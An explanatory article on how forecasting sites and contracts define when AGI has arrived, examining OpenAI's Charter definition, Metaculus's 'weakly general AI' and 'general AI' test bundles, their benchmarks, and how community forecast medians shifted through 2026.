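# Resolution criteria for AGI in forecasting questions and commercial contracts

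## What resolution criteria are and why AGI needs them

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a machine with roughly human-level ability across most kinds of task. Forecasters publish dates for its arrival, traders bet on those dates, and Microsoft and OpenAI spent years under a contract whose terms would change once AGI existed. These arrangements need resolution criteria, which are the written conditions that determine when and how a question or bet settles. One line is enough for a football match, but the conditions for AGI can run to several paragraphs, and people still argue over them because researchers and companies mean different things by the term.

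Four websites host many of the public questions about AGI. On Metaculus, forecasters submit probabilities and earn scores for accuracy without staking money, which is how the company distinguishes itself from prediction markets in its explainer *Less Noise, More Truth*. Polymarket is a prediction market where traders buy tokens that pay $1 each if the chosen outcome happens and nothing if it does not. Kalshi's *How are prediction markets regulated?* describes the company as a financial exchange that sells event contracts under the supervision of a US federal agency, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission. According to its founders, James, Stephen and Austin, Manifold uses play money and lets anyone open a market and decide how it resolves.

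### How a question resolves

Metaculus questions follow the usual process. A user drafts a question, volunteer moderators check the wording, and forecasters enter probabilities until the question closes. An administrator then compares events with the written criteria and resolves the question. A yes-or-no question can resolve Yes, No, Ambiguous if nobody can establish what happened, or Annulled if the facts are clear but the wording doesn't cover them. Forecasters get no score for Ambiguous or Annulled questions. For questions about a date, the site publishes a community median, which is the date that forecasters together consider as likely to be too early as too late, with recent forecasts counting for more.

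Metaculus calls the criteria "akin to a legal contract" because readers need to understand them the same way. If two people read them carefully and reach different but reasonable interpretations, one will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. The combined forecast also suffers because it blends answers to two different questions.

An administrator trying to resolve "Will AGI exist by 2030?" would get stuck on nearly every word. It is unclear whether a model "exists" if it runs inside a laboratory and no outsider has examined it, whether "by 2030" means before the year starts or before it ends, and which machines are AGI. In its *Question writing and submission guidelines*, Metaculus asks question writers to apply the Clairvoyance Test, which it credits to the political scientist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who sees the future could tell you definitively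 whether events had satisfied its criteria. One of Metaculus's examples of a question that does poorly on the test is "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" The AGI question does poorly for the same reason, because a clairvoyant could see every machine running in 2030 and everything each one can do, and would still have to ask which of them count as AGI.

Everyday words can also make a question hard to resolve. Juan Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (2021) describes a 2016 bet between Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product (such as meat grown from cells) for under $100. As the deadline approached, it was unclear who had won. One candidate was a company's test kitchen, but it might not have counted as a restaurant, and it might not have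 sold its cultured meat, which it at first served for free. "Regularly" could refer to the run-up to the deadline or to any stretch of time before it. The bet went to an arbiter.

### The parts of a criterion

A question that an administrator can resolve has five parts, as in this invented example: "Before January 1, 2030, will a single AI system score at least 90 percent on the written medical licensing exam, according to results that the examiners publish, with Metaculus administrators deciding?" The exam score is the proxy, an observable measure that stands in for what one wants to know. Ninety percent is the threshold, the examiners' published results are the accepted evidence, the administrators are the resolver, and January 1, 2030 is the deadline. Passing the exam would fall far short of AGI, but bettors would have little reason to dispute the resolution.

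The exact threshold in a question often decides its answer. *Best practices for question writing*, a guide for technical forecasting questions that lists "AGI" as an ambiguous term, uses the example of asking when machines will be able to do 100 percent of jobs at about the level of the median employee. The date could be very different at 99.999 percent, because a threshold of 100 percent includes a few odd occupations (the guide names underwater basket weaving) that may resist automation for uninteresting reasons.

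The source used to resolve a question must still be usable at the deadline. A newspaper can close and a statistical agency can change its method, so Metaculus advises question writers to name a fallback source. It also wants them to be clear about whether they care about the source or the fact behind it. In its examples, a question on when the World Health Organization will announce the end of the COVID-19 pandemic is about the announcement, while one on whether 2021 will be the hottest year on record according to NASA is about the temperature, which NASA happens to measure. Metaculus assumes that a question concerns the fact unless the writer stresses otherwise. This distinction matters for a question on whether OpenAI will announce AGI, because the writer could mean to forecast either the announcement or the existence of AGI itself.

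Long horizons make all of this harder. Gil points out that they leave more time for the world to change in ways that break the wording, and AGI questions often run for a decade or more. Titles can also mislead. Metaculus tells its moderators to check that a question's title makes neither a stronger nor a weaker claim than its criteria, but a short title containing "AGI" will almost always claim more than any checkable criterion. Metaculus counts its question on the arrival of AGI among its most-cited, and someone who reads the forecast date in a news article may never see the conditions attached to it.

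### How a proxy fails

Suppose two friends bet on whether a third will learn Spanish by Christmas, and they agree to settle it by whether she passes a certain exam. The exam is a proxy for knowing Spanish, and it can be wrong in either direction. She might pass by cramming from past papers and still be unable to order lunch in Madrid. Or she might move to Madrid, become fluent by October and never take the exam. In both cases the bet has a clear winner, but it is the wrong friend.

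Real questions can resolve Yes without the event their author had in mind, or No even though it happened. *Best practices for question writing* adapts a case from the Good Judgment Project, a forecasting research programme, about an incident causing loss of life in the contested South China Sea. The author presumably had a clash between states in mind, but a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have satisfied the wording. Gil recounts a contract on the Tradesports exchange about whether North Korea would launch a test missile by a certain date. The launch happened, but the contract required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The department declined to give it, citing national security, and the contract resolved No. Gil does not think the contract's writers were obviously careless, since the department's reports normally track launches, and I wouldn't blame anyone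 for not foreseeing the problem.

A question can also miss the arrival of a capability because nobody runs the test, a problem that matters especially for tests of machines. The same guide describes a question about when an AI agent would reach superhuman skill at the video game *Angry Birds* without hardcoded knowledge. Few people were entering the yearly competition, so the forecast depended on whether anyone with money and competence would take an interest, and hardly at all on how difficult the game is for a machine. An AGI question built on an elaborate or expensive test carries the same risk.

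Tighter wording does not fix these failures and can make them worse. According to Gil, the less room the criteria leave for interpretation, the less a resolver can do when events satisfy the letter of a question but not its spirit. A trusted arbiter with some discretion could have resolved the missile contract correctly. But traders would then have been forecasting the arbiter's decision as well as the missile, and those who distrusted the arbiter might have stayed away. Every AGI criterion involves the same trade-off between precise wording and room for judgment.

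### What a judge would do with OpenAI's definition

The best-known definition of AGI is in OpenAI's Charter, a 2018 statement of principles, which defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The definition includes no test, designated decision-maker or deadline. That is fine for a mission statement, but it causes problems when a judge is asked to apply the definition.

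"Highly autonomous" doesn't specify how much human supervision is allowed. A system might work alone for a week on a task that a person chose, then need that person to approve a purchase or notice that the task no longer makes sense. The judge would have to decide whether that system qualifies. Because "systems" is plural, the judge would also have to decide whether a hundred specialised products, each good at one trade, together count as AGI.

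"Outperform humans" doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. The comparison could be with the average adult, the typical person in the job or the best in the field. It also doesn't specify how to measure performance. A translation program might write slightly worse prose than a professional but take a thousandth of the time at a tiny fraction of the cost. An employer might prefer the program while a literary editor might not, and both could claim to be measuring performance.

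The phrase "most economically valuable work" leaves the largest choices open, including whether work covers cooking, nursing and bricklaying, which would require capable robots, or only desk jobs. The result also depends on whether "most" is measured by workers or by wages. If, hypothetically, desk jobs employed 40 percent of a country's workers and paid 60 percent of its wages, a system that beat people at every desk job and nothing else would pass by wages but fail by workers. The mix of jobs also changes over time. Once software does a task for pennies, employers stop paying people to do it, and people shift towards work that machines do badly. A judge who measures against the jobs of 2018 might therefore find that AGI has arrived, while one who measures against the jobs that exist at the time of judging might keep finding that it has not.

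OpenAI's Charter commits the company to stop competing with, and start assisting, a safety-conscious project that comes close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", with the specifics left to case-by-case agreements. Applying this trigger would mean estimating the odds of building AGI without settled criteria for what counts as AGI. In *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) found the Charter's wording unchanged since at least March 2019 and remarked that an agreement that depends on knowing when AGI has arrived needs "something a little more concrete". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), restated the mission in *Our principles*, promising that AGI will benefit all of humanity without defining it.

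Other definitions would require the judge to look at different evidence. *A Definition of AGI* sets the bar at the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. It measures this with psychological tests adapted from those designed for people, across ten areas such as reasoning and memory, and does not consider jobs or wages. The policy researcher Helen Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, argues that such differences used to matter little, because machines that improved evenly would have met all the definitions at about the same time. Machines have instead improved unevenly, so they could meet different definitions at widely separated dates. She notes that in 2025 and early 2026 serious people were already declaring AGI achieved, while others put it a decade or more away.

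### Why forecasters insist on something checkable

Forecasters object to leaving "AGI" vague partly because they score their predictions, and nobody can score an argument about a word. The rationalist community, a loose movement centred on the online forum LessWrong, has a more general objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky set out in his 2007 essay *Making Beliefs Pay Rent (in Anticipated Experiences)*. In his example, two people dispute whether a tree that falls in an empty forest makes a sound. One means vibrations in the air and the other means something that a mind hears. Both would expect a sound recorder in the forest to make the same recording, so they disagree only about what the word means.

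Yudkowsky requires a belief to lead its holder to expect some things and rule out others, though the belief can be about something invisible, such as atoms. Some disputes about AGI fail that requirement. If one person thinks AGI arrived in 2025 and another thinks it is ten years away, but both expect the same products, layoffs and scientific results next year, they disagree about the label. If their expectations differ, a question with good criteria will identify the difference and eventually show who was right.

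### Four kinds of proxy

Nobody can observe AGI directly, so question writers and lawyers use four kinds of substitute. The most obvious is test results. The criteria name the tests and the required scores, and the resolver waits for a published result. This leaves the resolver relatively little to decide, but test results are the substitute most exposed to the Spanish exam problem, because a developer can train a system for a test.

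A company's statement is even easier to check, and markets on Polymarket and Kalshi have used such statements, each under its own written rules. Metaculus warns its moderators against questions that depend on a person or group saying particular words, unless the words are formal or well-defined terms. Its example is a question about when a losing presidential candidate will concede. A public figure under pressure tends to choose vague language, and forecasters then argue over whether it was close enough. An AI company faces similar pressure when investors and regulators will react to the word "AGI" and a contract depends on it.

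A financial criterion is attractive because accountants already know how to measure money. According to press reports that Willison cites, Microsoft and OpenAI at one stage defined AGI by the ability to generate about $100 billion in profits. Large stakes create the problem described by Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. Gil gives the example of a bet on a website's daily visits, which anyone with enough at stake could inflate with bots.

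The remaining option is to ask experts, through a panel, a survey or a single appointed judge. Metaculus does something similar for the questions it considers most important. It refers them to a Resolution Council, an individual or group with authority to choose the resolution that best fits the question. Experts can notice when events meet a criterion's wording but not its intent. They can also disagree, be swayed or not know the answer. In the cultured-meat bet, the arbiter tightened the wording and reached a decision, but was still not certain it was right.

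## Metaculus's four tests for "weakly general AI"

One question on Metaculus replaces AGI entirely with test results. Anthony's *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020) opened on 18 January 2020, and about 1,800 people had forecast on it by October 2026. It is a test-bundle question, which resolves only when one system has passed every test on a list. The system has to:

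- pass for a person in conversation, and do so reliably, in a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90 percent on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense about pronouns, on a data set where people also score 90 percent or more;
- reach the 75th percentile of that year's students on the full mathematics section of an SAT (the American college admissions exam) from about 2015 to 2020, working only from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
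- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the screen and the standard controls, and explore all 24 rooms within the equivalent of 100 hours of real-time play.

Anthony is generous in describing all four tests as easy for "a typical college-educated human", since about three in four students miss the required 75th-percentile score by definition.

He also requires "a single unified software system", integrated enough, for example, to explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or name the objects on the screen while it plays a video game. He wanted to exclude programs cobbled together from specialised parts.

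A public demonstration or a "confident credible statement" from developers that their existing system can pass would resolve the question. If people dispute the claim, Anthony and two AI experts of his choosing vote on it. The question then resolves to the first date on which the system and its capabilities were publicly described, which could be long before the vote.

### From "AGI" to "weakly general"

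The Metaculus question was originally titled *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?*, and in that version Anthony used the same four tests to define "an artificial general intelligence". He conceded that AGI is difficult to define, and wrote that his list set "an arguably somewhat lower bar" than a separate question about an adversarial test. By March 2023, according to a copy of the text in Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020), the title had changed to "weakly general" AI, the tests defined only an "AI system", and the remark about the lower bar was gone. The wording of the tests had not changed, and the limit on SAT exams in the training data, the "unified" condition and the three-person vote all remained. Another Metaculus question, about the "first general AI system", sets harder tests, including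 one in robotics.

The new title was more accurate, but people still read too much into the question. The Decoder, a news site, said that a weakly general system would manage everything an ordinary graduate finds easy. Anthony claims only that a graduate could easily perform these four tasks.

### Pronouns and exam pages

A Winograd schema is a sentence with an ambiguous pronoun that a reader can resolve only by knowing something about the world. In "The ladder wouldn't fit in the van because it was too long," the word "it" means the ladder. If "long" is changed to "short," "it" means the van. The grammar is the same in both versions, so researchers hoped that a machine would need some common sense to score well. The question specifies a "robust" version because programs could sometimes guess the answers in early sets from word associations. Winogrande, the example it names, is a larger set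 whose makers tried to filter out such sentences.

In February 2026, Blockchain News relayed a tally by Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, that counted three of the four tests as met: the conversation test by GPT-4.5, the Winograd test by GPT-3 and the SAT by GPT-4. The Winograd entry looks too generous. OpenAI reported that GPT-3 scored close to 90 percent on the small original set of schemas but below 80 percent on Winogrande, where GPT-4 scored 87.5 percent. Later models have probably passed the Winograd test, but the tally isn't good evidence of that because it credits GPT-3.

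The case that GPT-4 meets the SAT criterion is stronger. OpenAI reported a score of 700 out of 800 on the mathematics section in 2023, well above the 600 that Anthony gives as the 75th percentile for 2016. The requirement to work from page images was an obstacle in 2020, when most language models accepted only text, but it is a small one now that general models routinely read photographs and scans.

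Anthony's limit on the training data guards against memorisation, but developers train large models on huge collections of internet text, and old SAT papers are widely available online. On Victor Li's Manifold market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader guessed that every current language model had SAT questions somewhere in its training data, and added that nobody would exclude them "just to satisfy some Metaculus criteria".

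The guess is hard to check, because the leading companies don't publish full lists of what they train on. The criterion also calls for an exam from 2015 to 2020, which has had years to spread across the web. A new exam would test for memorisation much better, but it falls outside that date range. Taken literally, the criterion could disqualify every leading model from an exam that each would easily pass.

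### Twenty-four rooms

*Montezuma's Revenge* is a 1984 game in which an explorer climbs through an underground pyramid, collecting keys and avoiding skulls and long falls. The first level has 24 rooms. The game became a standard challenge in reinforcement learning, where a program improves by trial and error from a reward such as the game's score. It is difficult because the score rarely changes. In the first room, the player must cross ladders and a rope and get past a skull to reach a key. A program that presses buttons at random almost never reaches the key, so it gets almost no reward to learn from.

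Researchers have tried giving programs an artificial curiosity by adding a reward for reaching something new. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) reports that most of these agents still failed to score at all on *Montezuma's Revenge*. DeepMind's Agent57 outscored typical human players on 57 Atari games, including this one. But it could play only one of them well at a time, as the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante pointed out in *Inteligência artificial aprende a jogar 57 jogos de Atari melhor que humanos*. Anthony's test sets a number of rooms and a limit on playing time, and doesn't measure points.

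Go-Explore, a method designed for games of this kind, comes closest on the room requirement. It keeps an archive of the places it has reached, returns to one of them and explores from there. In the experiments in *TopoExplore* (2026), Go-Explore reached the last of the 24 rooms in 62 percent of 50 runs, and the successful runs took a median of 42 million frames. At the Atari's 60 frames a second, that is about 194 hours of play, nearly twice the 100 hours Anthony allows.

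*TopoExplore* also tested a refinement that rewards the agent for entering a room after it has visited all the surrounding rooms. The refined agent found rooms faster at first, but its lead had faded by two million frames, and it finished no better than Go-Explore. Go-Explore's original form also may not count as fair play, because it returns to a place by reloading a saved state of the game, which a human player with a joystick can't do. A Go-Explore agent also could not hold a conversation or take an exam.

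No general model appears to have a published run through the 24 rooms. The nearest work from 2026, *LLM-assisted Semantic Option Discovery for Facilitating Adaptive Deep Reinforcement Learning*, combined a learning agent with a language model and tested it only on the first room, where the key was worth 100 points and the door 300. The researchers also gave the agent a ready-made description of the room, consisting of four locations and whether the character held the key.

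General models did, however, make striking progress on other games in September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra:

- Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, described how Astra won the notoriously unforgiving dungeon game *NetHack* on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. Astra wrote the software that connected it to the game, and Kenny didn't read the code.
- An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had Astra play through the puzzle game *Portal*, at a list price of $571 in computing charges, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*.
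- On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96 percent of levels, as ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports.

Before Astra, Julian Togelius of New York University and his colleagues wrote that a language model will almost certainly fail at a game it hasn't seen. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* explains this view at length. The ARC-AGI-3 result makes that claim hard to defend as a general rule.

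None of this passes Anthony's test. *NetHack* waits for each move, and Kenny's agent played through a text terminal with access to the game's source code. The *Portal* agent received the character's position along with its screenshots, and the game was paused while Astra was thinking. Anthony allows "just visual inputs" and counts hours of "real-time play". He doesn't say whether thinking time counts while the game is paused. If it doesn't, a slow model could still qualify.

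He also sets no limit on prior knowledge of the game. A model trained on forty years of walkthroughs may already be able to locate the keys, so it is unclear what it would be learning. Even so, a system that can finish *Portal* this way should have a fair chance at *Montezuma's Revenge*, and someone may well try it soon.

### One system, and someone to test it

The "unified" condition excluded more in 2020 than it does today. Language models and Atari agents were then separate programs from separate research traditions, and it was reasonable to doubt that anyone would combine them. One forecaster on the question predicted 2034, partly for that reason, then moved to 2026 after DeepMind announced in 2022 that Gato, a single network, could chat and play Atari games.

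The condition forbids a bundle of specialised parts, but it doesn't forbid training one network on exactly these four tasks. Such a network could satisfy the wording and be poor at everything else.

Agents that write software raise a newer difficulty. Suppose a general model passes the conversation, pronoun and SAT tests unaided, but for the Atari game it writes a copy of Go-Explore, runs it and reports that the program has found all 24 rooms. Anthony's panel would have to decide whether this counts as the model solving the problem, as a good engineer would, or as a specialised program playing the game, which Anthony wanted to rule out. The panel's two experts might easily disagree.

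Someone also needs a reason to run the tests. Companies advertise new models with difficult tests, and a high score on Winogrande or a school exam no longer impresses customers. On Li's market, a trader who bet 500 units of play money on No cited *Montezuma's Revenge* and the "unified" requirement.

But the Atari game no longer requires a company's involvement. Kenny and CozyBlaze got their results as individuals, and a $200 subscription covered CozyBlaze's *Portal* run. The training-data limit still depends on developers, since only they can disclose what a model was trained on or exclude the SAT papers, and they have no commercial reason to do either. If Anthony and his experts enforce that limit strictly, it may delay the question's resolution longer than the game does. They might instead decide that the limit no longer matters for models that can do far harder mathematics, but forecasters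 would then have to predict how lenient the panel will be.

### Why a bundle resolves late

A test bundle resolves on the latest of its tests' dates. If systems had passed three tests by 2023 and the last one fell in 2028, the bundle would resolve in 2028 at the earliest. Write T₁ to T₄ for the four dates and T for the date of the bundle. Then T is at least max(T₁, T₂, T₃, T₄), and for any date t

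P(T ≤ t) ≤ min P(Tᵢ ≤ t).

The chance that the question has resolved by a given date can't exceed the chance that the hardest test has been passed by then, because resolution requires passing all four tests.

How far below that ceiling the chance falls depends on how the tests are related. The probabilities in this table are invented and do not yet account for the requirement that one system pass every test.

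| Chance of a pass by the end of | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversation test | 80% | 90% | 95% |
| Winograd schemas | 90% | 95% | 98% |
| SAT, with the training-data limit | 70% | 80% | 90% |
| *Montezuma's Revenge* | 40% | 60% | 80% |
| All four, if independent | 20% | 41% | 67% |
| All four, if fully correlated | 40% | 60% | 80% |

If the tests are independent, the chance of passing all four is the product of the individual chances. For 2027 that is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80 × 0.60, or about 41 percent. If the tests are fully correlated, then whenever machines can pass a harder test they can also pass the easier ones, so the chance of passing all four is the same as the chance of passing the Atari game, 60 percent.

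The choice affects the forecast date. Each test in the table is more likely than not to be passed by the end of 2027, but if the tests are independent, the median date for passing all four is in 2028.

Real tests are neither independent nor fully correlated. Better general models raise the chances of passing all four together, which moves the result towards the bottom row. The training-data limit has the opposite effect, because the larger data sets that improve a model's skills are also more likely to contain ten SAT exams. In the worst case the failures never overlap, so the invented failure chances for 2027 (10, 5, 20 and 40 percent) add up to 75 percent, and the chance of passing all four is 25 percent. The four estimates are therefore consistent with any chance from 25 to 60 percent.

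The single-system requirement lowers all of these figures. If there is a one-in-five chance that nobody has built one system that passes all four tests, even after separate systems have passed each one, the 41 percent drops to 33 and the 60 percent to 48.

### A median that kept moving

In early 2020 the community median for the question was 2050, according to The Decoder. It later stood at October 2042, and about a year after that it had moved more than sixteen years earlier, to January 2026, although the question's tests had not changed. Gato explains some of this shift, since it bore directly on whether one system could do such different things. Much of the rest probably came from excitement about language models, which were improving quickly at conversation and exams but had not explored the 24 rooms.

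When Li opened his market, the median was 18 October 2025. That day passed and the question stayed open. A median leaves half the probability for later dates, so this does not by itself show that the forecast was wrong. Forecasters had also revised their estimates well before that day, as the more recent medians show.

| Source and date | Community median | Distance away |
|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, 18 July 2025 | 2 May 2027 | 21 months |
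| Metaculus, 31 August 2025 | 19 April 2027 | 20 months |
| Anthony, 30 October 2025 | 17 October 2027 | 24 months |
| Metaculus, 20 June 2026 | 23 June 2028 | 24 months |
| Metaculus, 26 July 2026 | 23 August 2028 | 25 months |
| Metaculus, October 2026 | 3 September 2027 | 10 to 11 months |

Between August 2025 and July 2026 the median moved sixteen months later, from April 2027 to August 2028, while AI companies released one stronger model after another. Eleven of those sixteen months are the time that passed between the two readings, so the change suggests less pessimism about AI than its size implies. As the last column shows, the median stayed about two years away from October to July.

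The median would stay a constant distance ahead if forecasters gave the question roughly the same chance of resolving every month, whatever had happened the month before. A steady chance of 3 percent a month, for example, always puts the median about 23 months ahead. If forecasters had expected models to reach the required capability on a predictable trend, each month of progress would have brought the median closer. The pattern is more consistent with forecasters waiting for somebody to run the tests, or for the panel to relax a condition, than for models to become capable enough.

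Alternatively, some forecasters may have read the criteria more carefully as the date approached and noticed the training-data limit. The crowd also changes, and many people rarely return to update their forecasts. A related question, Metaculus' *When will AI be able to learn to play Montezuma's Revenge* (2021), gives the machine only 30 minutes to learn the game, a far stricter limit than the bundle's 100 hours. In 2025 its 61 forecasters had a median of 29 January 2026, more than a year earlier than the median for the whole bundle. If both crowds were consistent, most of the bundle's delay had to come from something other than the game. But with only 61 people in one of them, the crowds may just have disagreed.

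By October 2026 the median had moved almost a year earlier, to September 2027. The timing suggests Astra's performance in games was the main reason, since it was relevant to the one test that Mollick's tally had left open. A quarter of the probability was now on dates before 23 September 2026, which had already passed. Some of that may come from old forecasts that nobody has updated. It also makes sense under Anthony's rules, which let the panel decide later that a system already described in public had met the criteria, and backdate the resolution.

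Other forecasts depend on the date the panel chooses. Metaculus also hosts a question about how many months will separate weak AGI from the first superintelligent AI, and its median in October 2026 was 28.1 months. If the panel dates weak AGI late because nobody had tried an Atari game, the measured gap will shrink by the length of the delay, even if the AI systems themselves arrived no later.

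## Metaculus's "first general AI system" and its robotics test

Metaculus has a harder counterpart to Anthony's question, without the word "weakly" in its title. Matthew Barnett, an AI forecasting researcher, opened *When will the first general AI system be devised* on 23 August 2020, and about 1,900 people had forecast on it by October 2026. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of expert forecasts by the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, treats the median of this question as the Metaculus forecast for AGI.

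Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies the criteria in full for a market on the same outcome. A single system has to:

- reliably pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, in which judges try to expose the machine and everyone can send text, images and audio files;
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of the Ferrari 312 T4 racing car, or something equivalent, on its own, when it has "appropriate actuators" (motors, arms and hands) and instructions that a person could read;
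- answer at least 75 percent of the questions correctly in every subject of MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark, and 90 percent on average;
- solve at least 90 percent of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS, with one attempt at each.

Anthony described his tests as easy for a typical graduate. Barnett claims only that "at least some humans" can complete each of his, and probably no one person could complete them all.

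These criteria must have been rewritten after forecasting began, because the MMLU paper came out in September 2020 and the APPS paper in May 2021. A later revision removed the 75 percent floor.

### Three routes to resolution

Barnett's rules for resolving his question resemble Anthony's. The question resolves when the first of three things happens: a demonstration of a system that meets all the criteria, a credible statement from developers that an existing system could meet them, or a majority vote by a committee of Barnett and two AI experts he chooses. He backdates the resolution as Anthony does.

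The developer's statement matters more for Barnett's tests than for Anthony's because Barnett's are more expensive to run. A company would have to recruit judges for a two-hour test and film a robot building a car. It could instead announce that its system can do these things, and Metaculus would then have to decide how much to trust a company whose investors want the claim to be true.

Barnett would have one of the committee's three votes, but he has called these criteria "out of date". He wrote this in a comment under a post that had labelled his definition *Barnettian AGI*, and recommended a newer question of his, which consists of a stricter Turing test and has no robotics requirement. Forecasters can only guess whether he would now be lenient about the Ferrari model or apply the original wording strictly. Metaculus administrators also affect the resolution, because they decide whether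 the Turing test was well designed.

Barnett also keeps Anthony's "unified" condition, so the system should, for example, be able to name the parts and report its progress while building the model.

### Fifty-seven subjects and their answer keys

MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding) is a benchmark of nearly 16,000 questions, each with four possible answers. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues assembled it from 57 subjects, ranging from elementary mathematics to virology and professional law. Random guessing scores about 25 percent, and GPT-3 scored about 44 percent when the benchmark came out.

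AI models met the average-score requirement on MMLU some time ago. OpenAI reported 86.4 percent for GPT-4 in March 2023, and Google reported 90.0 percent for Gemini Ultra that December. Google sampled 32 answers to each question and took the majority answer when there was a clear one. With a single answer per question, Gemini Ultra scored 83.7 percent. Barnett rules out repeated attempts for APPS but not for MMLU, so the higher score arguably counted. This stopped mattering in 2024, when OpenAI reported about 92 percent for its o1 model.

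Some of MMLU's answer keys are wrong, which complicates the requirement to score at least 75 percent in every subject. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema and colleagues (2024) rechecked thousands of the questions by hand and estimated that about 6.5 percent of the benchmark's questions contain an error, such as a wrong key, several correct options or wording too vague to answer. Among the virology questions they checked, 57 percent had an error.

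A rough formula shows the effect. Suppose a share *w* of a subject's keys are wrong and a knowledgeable model loses those marks. If it answers a share *a* of the sound questions correctly, it scores about

a × (1 − w).

When a quarter of a subject's answer keys are wrong, a model with perfect knowledge scores exactly 75 percent, and one that gets 95 percent of the sound questions right scores 71 and fails. The effect is smaller over the whole benchmark, where, with *w* at 6.5 percent, a model has to get about 96 percent of the sound questions right to average 90. The formula is too pessimistic about questions that are only vague, since a good model can often guess what the examiner meant. But a single subject with a bad key is enough to make a model fail a requirement that covers all 57 subjects.

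A model can still reach the minimum score by memorising the wrong answers, which have been on the internet since 2020. Barnett presumably added the minimum to require breadth, but in a subject like virology it may reward a model for having seen the answers.

The floor had been removed by 15 March 2026. The copy of the criteria in Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus AGI Question* requires only the 90 percent average, which several models have met. The faulty answer keys would be a good reason for the change, but forecasters before and after it were answering slightly different questions. The Manifold page, which is meant to follow Metaculus, also still displays a condition that Metaculus no longer has.

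Metaculus also hosts a question about this benchmark alone, *When will AI achieve competency on multi-choice questions* (2020). It was still open in November 2025, almost two years after Google's announcement, with 91 forecasters and a median forecast of 5 January 2026. Either a reported average above 90 percent was not enough to resolve the question, or no one had resolved it yet.

### One attempt at each program

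APPS is a set of 10,000 programming problems that Hendrycks, Steven Basart and colleagues gathered from coding websites, at introductory, interview and competition level. Barnett's threshold is "top-1 strict accuracy of at least 90.0%" on the interview-level problems. "Strict" means that a program must pass all of a problem's test cases. "Top-1" means that the model submits one program per problem, whereas a "top-k" score would count the best of several. Using only interview-level problems is lenient, because it leaves out the competition problems, which are the hardest.

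Every model in the original APPS paper solved fewer than 1% of the interview problems under strict scoring. A LessWrong post that Longterm Wiki reproduces, written when the question's median was in mid-2030, still listed coding and robotics among the tests where AI lagged. Its judgment about coding is now outdated. A model like Astra, which wrote its own software to play *NetHack*, would probably do very well on problems like those in APPS. But developers have moved on to newer coding benchmarks and seldom publish APPS scores, so someone would have to run the test to find out.

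In 2022 DeepMind's AlphaCode team checked by hand a sample of programs that had passed the APPS tests and found that 60 percent were wrong. Such loose tests make the threshold easier for a model to reach, whereas the errors in MMLU's answer key make it harder. Memorisation also helps, because solutions to many of the problems are online and Barnett sets no limit on training data like Anthony's limit on SAT papers.

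Published results are much further from meeting the conversation test than the two written tests. The GPT-4.5 conversations in Mollick's tally lasted five minutes and used only text, while Barnett's judges get two hours and can send photographs and recordings.

### Building the Ferrari

The 312 T4 was Ferrari's Formula One car in 1979. The criteria link to assembly guides from De Agostini, a publisher that sells large model kits in instalments. At 1:8 scale, the finished car is about half a metre long. Building it requires identifying small parts, assembling them in the right order and remembering what is already inside before closing a panel over it.

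No robot in published work appears to have built anything like it from the accompanying guide. Researchers have mostly worked on parts of the problem, such as reading the guide. *Manual2Skill++* (2025) tested whether models that take both pictures and text can turn a manual into a plan of which parts connect. Its 21 assembly tasks have 85 steps, and the furniture comes with original IKEA manuals. In one experiment, the researchers replaced a step with a blank page and left the model to infer it. A GPT model then got 22 percent of steps entirely right on one of the two measures and 41 percent on the other. Barnett's system would have the whole guide, but real guides do skip steps that their writers consider obvious.

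*Retrieval-Augmented Robots via Retrieve-Reason-Act* (2026) connected GPT-4o, a model from 2024, to a small wheeled robot in a simulation. The model used a furniture manual and a picture of numbered parts to choose which part the robot should bring next. It succeeded on items with up to nine parts. On a 12-part desk, it chose eight parts correctly and then picked a wrong one. The robot only had to fetch and carry the parts, not fasten them together.

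The most relevant evidence on newer models is *JARVIS* (2026), from October, which tested the whole process of reading a visual manual, planning the build, controlling the robot and reacting to errors. On hard tasks, giving the models a better set of commands raised the score only from 4.49 to 8.35, which the paper describes as a modest gain. Builds were harder when they needed more actions or started from a more complex scene, and the models seemed especially sensitive to the number of actions. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of long-range reasoning and of tracking the state of the build. In one configuration, GPT-5.1 read the manual and GPT-OSS-120B did the planning and execution. Barnett's committee would have to consider whether such a pair counts as one system.

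Other groups have focused on the physical side. *Fabrica* (2025) gave two robot arms CAD files in place of a manual and had them assemble objects including a gamepad, a stool and a car. Every method it tested had a near-zero chance of finishing some builds without human intervention, because certain steps failed consistently. Errors were also much larger in the real world than in simulation.

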